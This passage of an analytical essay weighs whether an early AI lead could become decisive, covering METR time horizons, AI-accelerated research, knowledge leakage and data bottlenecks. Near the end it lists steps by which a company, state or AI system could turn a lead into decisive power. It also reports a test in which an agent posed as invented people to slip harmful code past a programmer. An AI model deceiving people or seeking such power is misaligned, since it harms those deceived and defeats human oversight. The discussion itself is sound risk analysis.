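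The study also concludes that moderate food scarcity helps culture accumulate. Where food was plentiful, the longest lines of descent averaged only 102 notes. But those populations also had longer memories, which shortened survival even when food was scarce, and they lasted only 419 steps on average. Their longest lines grew by about 24 notes per hundred steps of survival, compared with 10 in the main condition. The lines may therefore have been shorter because the populations died out early, not because culture accumulated more slowly. Every agent used the same model, so these experiments can't show the effect of greater intelligence or scale.

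In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied three agents that remembered nothing between turns and shared a store of text that steadily decayed. The agents cooperated without being told to, worked out ways to manage the store, and kept up themes for longer than the text would have lasted. That requires some form of retention, but it doesn't show that the agents got better at anything.

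Agents may also run short of new ideas in long experiments. In *TerraLingua*, most notes scored zero for novelty, and only about one in 500 in the main condition scored high. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversations between language models. The models kept introducing new words, but the range of meanings generally stopped growing early in a conversation. Human writing on the same topics was more varied in both words and meanings.

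## Would an early lead in AI become decisive?

AI companies have been building on their own earlier work for years, with far more people and computing power than any experiment on groups of agents. By late 2026, their record showed that progress in AI had probably begun to speed itself up, but there was little sign that the leading company was pulling away from the others.

### What the measures of progress capture

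METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the best-known measure, the time horizon. It pays skilled programmers and engineers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from how long the task takes people. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models' horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. Growth may therefore have sped up, although the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

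A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours or replace an employee for half a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from people new to a project, who take longer than someone who knows it well. Most of the tasks also have clear goals that software can score, and models did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole. The November tests added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

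Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Scores can rank models, but they can't show how much better one is than another. This makes it hard to tell whether a lead has widened. Suppose the leader's time horizon is 27 hours and a rival's is 15, and both double. The gap grows from 12 hours to 24, but the ratio stays the same. On an index that adds a fixed number of points for each doubling, the gap would not change. Measuring the lead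 in months avoids this problem, because the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present level is the same on any scale that ranks the models correctly.

These numbers measure what a model can do once somebody has given it a task, computers to run on and permission to act. They don't measure power, which also depends on who controls the computers and how rivals would respond.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

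If two developers' models both double their horizons every *T* months and one developer is *L* months behind, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/T).

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 and a six-month lead to about 3.2. The table also gives the factors for METR's earlier estimate and for hypothetical progress at twice the current rate.

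| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |

The factor stays the same as long as both developers keep doubling at the same rate, and it grows only while the leader is doubling faster than the rival. If the leader's horizon doubled every 3 months and the rival's every 3.6, a factor of 1.8 would become 2.8 after one year and 4.5 after two. The factor would also grow if progress accelerated for everyone, even if the rival stayed exactly three months behind, because the leader would always be doubling faster at any given time.

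A developer whose model can do 27-hour tasks when a rival's can do 15-hour ones has a valuable commercial advantage, but not nearly enough of one to prevail over all rivals combined. The comparison with human evolution is misleading here, because AI rivals are a few months behind the leader, whereas no other species was going to invent farming soon after humans did.

The lead among public models has also been changing hands. In September, Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra as clearly ahead of Fable 5.1 on many tests. Fable 5.2 then took the lead in November by five points, equal to roughly four months of progress at the index's earlier pace. OpenAI regained the lead eight days later because it already had a better model on the way. Leads between public models therefore depend partly on release dates. A real lead may also not show up in test scores once models are close to full marks, as GPT-6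 Astra was with 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A leader could keep growing faster than its rivals if its models helped it build the next ones. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up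 the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

The public part of this evidence is fairly thin. Progress on Anthropic's own version of the capability index was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws the graph and finds that it also fits a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR relied mainly on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check it.

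When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, which would be consistent with a widening lead. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The near tie in November also makes it unlikely that Anthropic's public models had pulled far ahead.

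Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change in the work of researchers. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find methods that get more out of it. The two effects multiply, so their growth rates add. If *c* is the growth from computing power and *m* the growth from better methods, doubling the total without changing *c* requires methods to grow at a rate of

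2(c + m) − c = c + 2m.

That is three times the old rate if the two sources used to contribute equally. Improving methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold.

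The match between the two estimates is less impressive than it seems, because squaring magnifies errors. If computing power and methods contribute equally, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would imply that AI had multiplied labour by anywhere from 2.6 to 25, even before allowing for harder discoveries.

Code output is easier to measure than research progress and can grow much faster. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes coding instant, their work can at most double in speed until they change how they spend their time. Thomas Kwa discussed this problem in July 2026, when Anthropic reported a large rise in code output. A company may also test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than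 those counts.

In OpenAI's later figures, AI agents help more with some research tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

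Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a leading model in September an 80 percent chance of completing a 26.7-hour task. Naam finds that internal data suggest a task length of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the forecast is 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 177 times as long as Google's.

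Part of that gap comes from the 80 percent threshold. If one request in five is impossible or too vague, no model can reach 80 percent on tasks of any length. At 50 percent, OpenAI's agents seem to have a horizon of a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27. Anthropic might also be well ahead of both companies, but it hasn't published comparable data. Even so, a tenfold gap is a good reason not to use horizons on tidy tasks to forecast what AI can do in a real laboratory.

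Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI think tank Forethought, splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that the first stage now looks much stronger than he had thought, and the third somewhat stronger. His view of the second has changed least. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most extreme claims about this bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. Davidson considers a runaway process far from inevitable.

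Other forecasters reacted more strongly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect that in 2027 a company would get more from AI researchers alone than from the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a large speedup by November was below 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They were right to update, but a model that has just missed by so much is not a reliable way to forecast the following year.

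If AI comes to drive AI research, that won't necessarily favour one company. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to help build better ones, and a weaker developer can pay to use a stronger one's public models. The leader gains a lasting advantage only from models that others can't use.

### Secrecy, money and computing power

Leading developers do have such models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. But the private advantage may be modest. The LessWrong user who redrew the graph noticed that two internal models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace.

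Developers also keep their methods secret. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy also delays what governments and the public learn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out nearly four months later, on 5 November, when the length of tasks AI can complete would have roughly doubled.

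Money could widen a lead for longer than secrecy could. A better model earns more, and its developer can spend the income on computing power for the next one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If that continued for two years, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's would rise six- to elevenfold. Such growth probably can't continue, because a company growing tenfold each year soon runs out of customers, and competition from open models pushes prices down. Spending on computing power also takes time to produce an advantage, because chips and data centres have to be built before anyone can rent them.

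### How knowledge leaks

Much of what a leading developer knows reaches its rivals. Researchers published the basic methods behind today's models, including the Transformer, the neural network design that most language models use. Competitors start from these methods, and once they know that something is possible, they can look for their own way to do it.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several other top researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI. Researchers who move resemble the visitors in the virus game, who carried one pair's discoveries to another. They probably help the field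 more than they help any one company stay ahead. But the best researchers may prefer to join the company that is already ahead, which would widen its lead.

Rivals can also distil a public model without hiring anyone who built it. Developers can prevent this by keeping the model private, but they lose the income and experience that public use would bring. Rivals would gain more from theft than from distillation. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights.

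Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model and build on it, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leaders. At the current doubling time, a six-month delay would leave them with horizons about a third as long. That is a real disadvantage, but the other great apes never had comparable access to what humans knew six months earlier.

Leakage helps rivals most when they have time to use what they learn. People take months to change jobs, and a large training run can also take months. If progress became ten times as fast, a rival that still took as long to copy each advance would fall much further behind. So the present near tie is good evidence about competition at today's speed, but weaker evidence about competition during an AI-driven research boom.

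### Can AI learn enough inside a data centre?

Some forecasters expect such a boom to happen almost entirely in software, as AI systems improve AI methods without waiting for more chips. One objection is that models need data, which can't grow nearly as fast. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that the need for data would slow progress but argues that progress would still accelerate.

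Forethought takes two obstacles most seriously. The first is a shortage of data about new methods. Today's models use current methods well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI invents a method, nobody will have written about it, so the AI's successors may be worse at using the new method than the old one. The second obstacle is data quality. Developers can now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate good work, but experts can't demonstrate work that is better than any human can do. AI would have to produce those examples itself, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time.

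The reply is that both obstacles make every step harder by about the same amount. In Christiano's example, the intervals between doublings of research speed start at six months and keep halving, for a total of 12 months. If each interval is 50 percent longer, the total is 18 months, and progress still accelerates. But the reply fails if the slowdown grows. If it doubled at every step, it would cancel the halving, and every interval would last six months. Forethought argues that the slowdown won't grow this way because AI will also get better at learning from little data.

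Forethought concedes that computing power might be a more serious obstacle. Some new methods work only in larger models, so progress might be half as fast if developers could not scale up. Forethought defines *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates without extra computing power only if *r* is above 1. If *r* would otherwise be 1.5, halving it to 0.75 would prevent this acceleration.

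Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that ability has to be gained through slow contact with the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. An AI confined to a data centre could keep raising its scores without getting better at anything else. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular coding benchmark. Most jobs don't have a good benchmark at all. People have written a lot about negotiation, but nobody has recorded every step of thousands of negotiations along with their results. Some information, such as whether customers like a product, doesn't exist until people react.

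Forethought answers that an AI could first invent a much better way of learning and then learn each job from as little experience as a person needs. A learning method can carry over to a new task even when knowledge from the old one doesn't. The program AlphaZero, for example, used the same method to master chess and Go. Reed doubts that an isolated AI could tell a good general learning method from a bad one without varied real problems to test them on.

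The evidence so far favours Reed's view of current models, since they are strongest where software can check the answers. It is less informative about whether a better learning method is possible, but humans do learn from far less data than today's models use. The two sides disagree less about AI research itself, because an AI company can test its systems on plenty of real research problems.

If Reed is right, a lead in automated research won't quickly become a lead in everything. Companies with many customers would have an advantage, especially if copies of a model can pool what they learn. So would anyone with rare data, such as Ukraine, which has records of drone warfare that no AI company could produce itself. Power would be more widely spread, and rivals would have more warning.

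### One mind or many

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) doubt that any single system will pull far ahead of the others, because they think intelligence has always grown through societies. Language let people build on each other's knowledge. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could do what none of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy those accounts made possible. Evans and colleagues expect the next step to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

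They also see a kind of society inside single models. In an earlier study by their group, models trained to reason produced something like a debate among several viewpoints, without being trained to debate. Encouraging such debate made the models more accurate. This shows that internal debate helps with hard problems, but not that larger societies of agents keep getting smarter. In the experiments that gave groups and single agents equal computation, the groups often did no better.

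The network scientist Petter Holme objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that societies also have ways of making people stupider together. Science, for instance, now produces less per unit of effort. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity to its present level of knowledge and collective stupidity now keeps it there. AI agents trained on that knowledge might then get stuck at the same point. Holme doesn't claim to know this, and would rather not argue from human society at all, since AI may soon develop in ways that have little in common with it. Holme also warns about the vested interests of people who promise breakthroughs. The essay on agent societies is by three people who work in a research team at Google.

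Holme's caution about the analogy seems right, and it applies equally to arguments for a fast takeoff that start from human evolution. The social view is also less reassuring because one company could own a whole society of agents. It could run millions of them in its own data centres, with its own rules and shared memory, and the company would hold the power even though the intelligence was collective.

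### From knowledge to power

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how quickly people and organisations adapt than by what models can do. Companies have to reorganise work, and governments have to develop expertise. On this view, existing institutions provide stability, though they need serious reform. A company with a much better model would still have to wait for others to adapt before it changed the economy.

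This is persuasive for hospitals and schools, where a new tool is of little use until staff change how they work. It is less reassuring about someone who wants to seize power, because an attacker doesn't need the victims to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that society should become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Whoever held the lead, a company, a state or an AI system, would have to take several steps to turn it into decisive power:

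1. Use the better models to find something valuable outside AI research, such as a weapon, a cheaper way to make goods or a route into other people's computers.
2. Test it in the real world until it works reliably.
3. Produce it on a large scale, which takes factories, energy, materials and workers.
4. Persuade governments and armed forces to cooperate, or leave them unable to resist.
5. Do all of this before rivals copy the discovery or join forces.

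Most of these steps take longer than AI developers' leads have lasted so far. A chip factory takes years to build, and a company that doesn't own one depends on suppliers, power companies and the government of the country it works in. A state would need fewer steps, because it already has an army and can order companies to help. A small lead in AI would therefore most likely matter by adding to power that somebody already has.

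Software attacks are the main exception, because they need no factory and can spread within hours. In one test that Axios describes, an Anthropic agent posed as several invented people to get harmful code past a programmer who had no part in the test. No known harm resulted, but a similar attack could give an AI system access to money or machines and let it skip part of the slow work. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, so how far an attacker gets depends on whether defenders find them first.

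A short lead in AI could also do a great deal of harm without becoming decisive. The Ngāpuhi, a Māori tribe, had muskets before most of their rivals and raided other tribes for years before the weapons spread, but they never came to rule those tribes.

The forces that close the gaps between developers protect people much less if AI systems as a class hold the power. When a method leaks or a rival distils a model, more AI systems end up with the same abilities, and people fall behind all of them at once. Much then depends on whether people keep control of the later steps and whether they can use some AI systems to check others. For now, people at leading developers choose the research goals, judge the results and decide which models to release.
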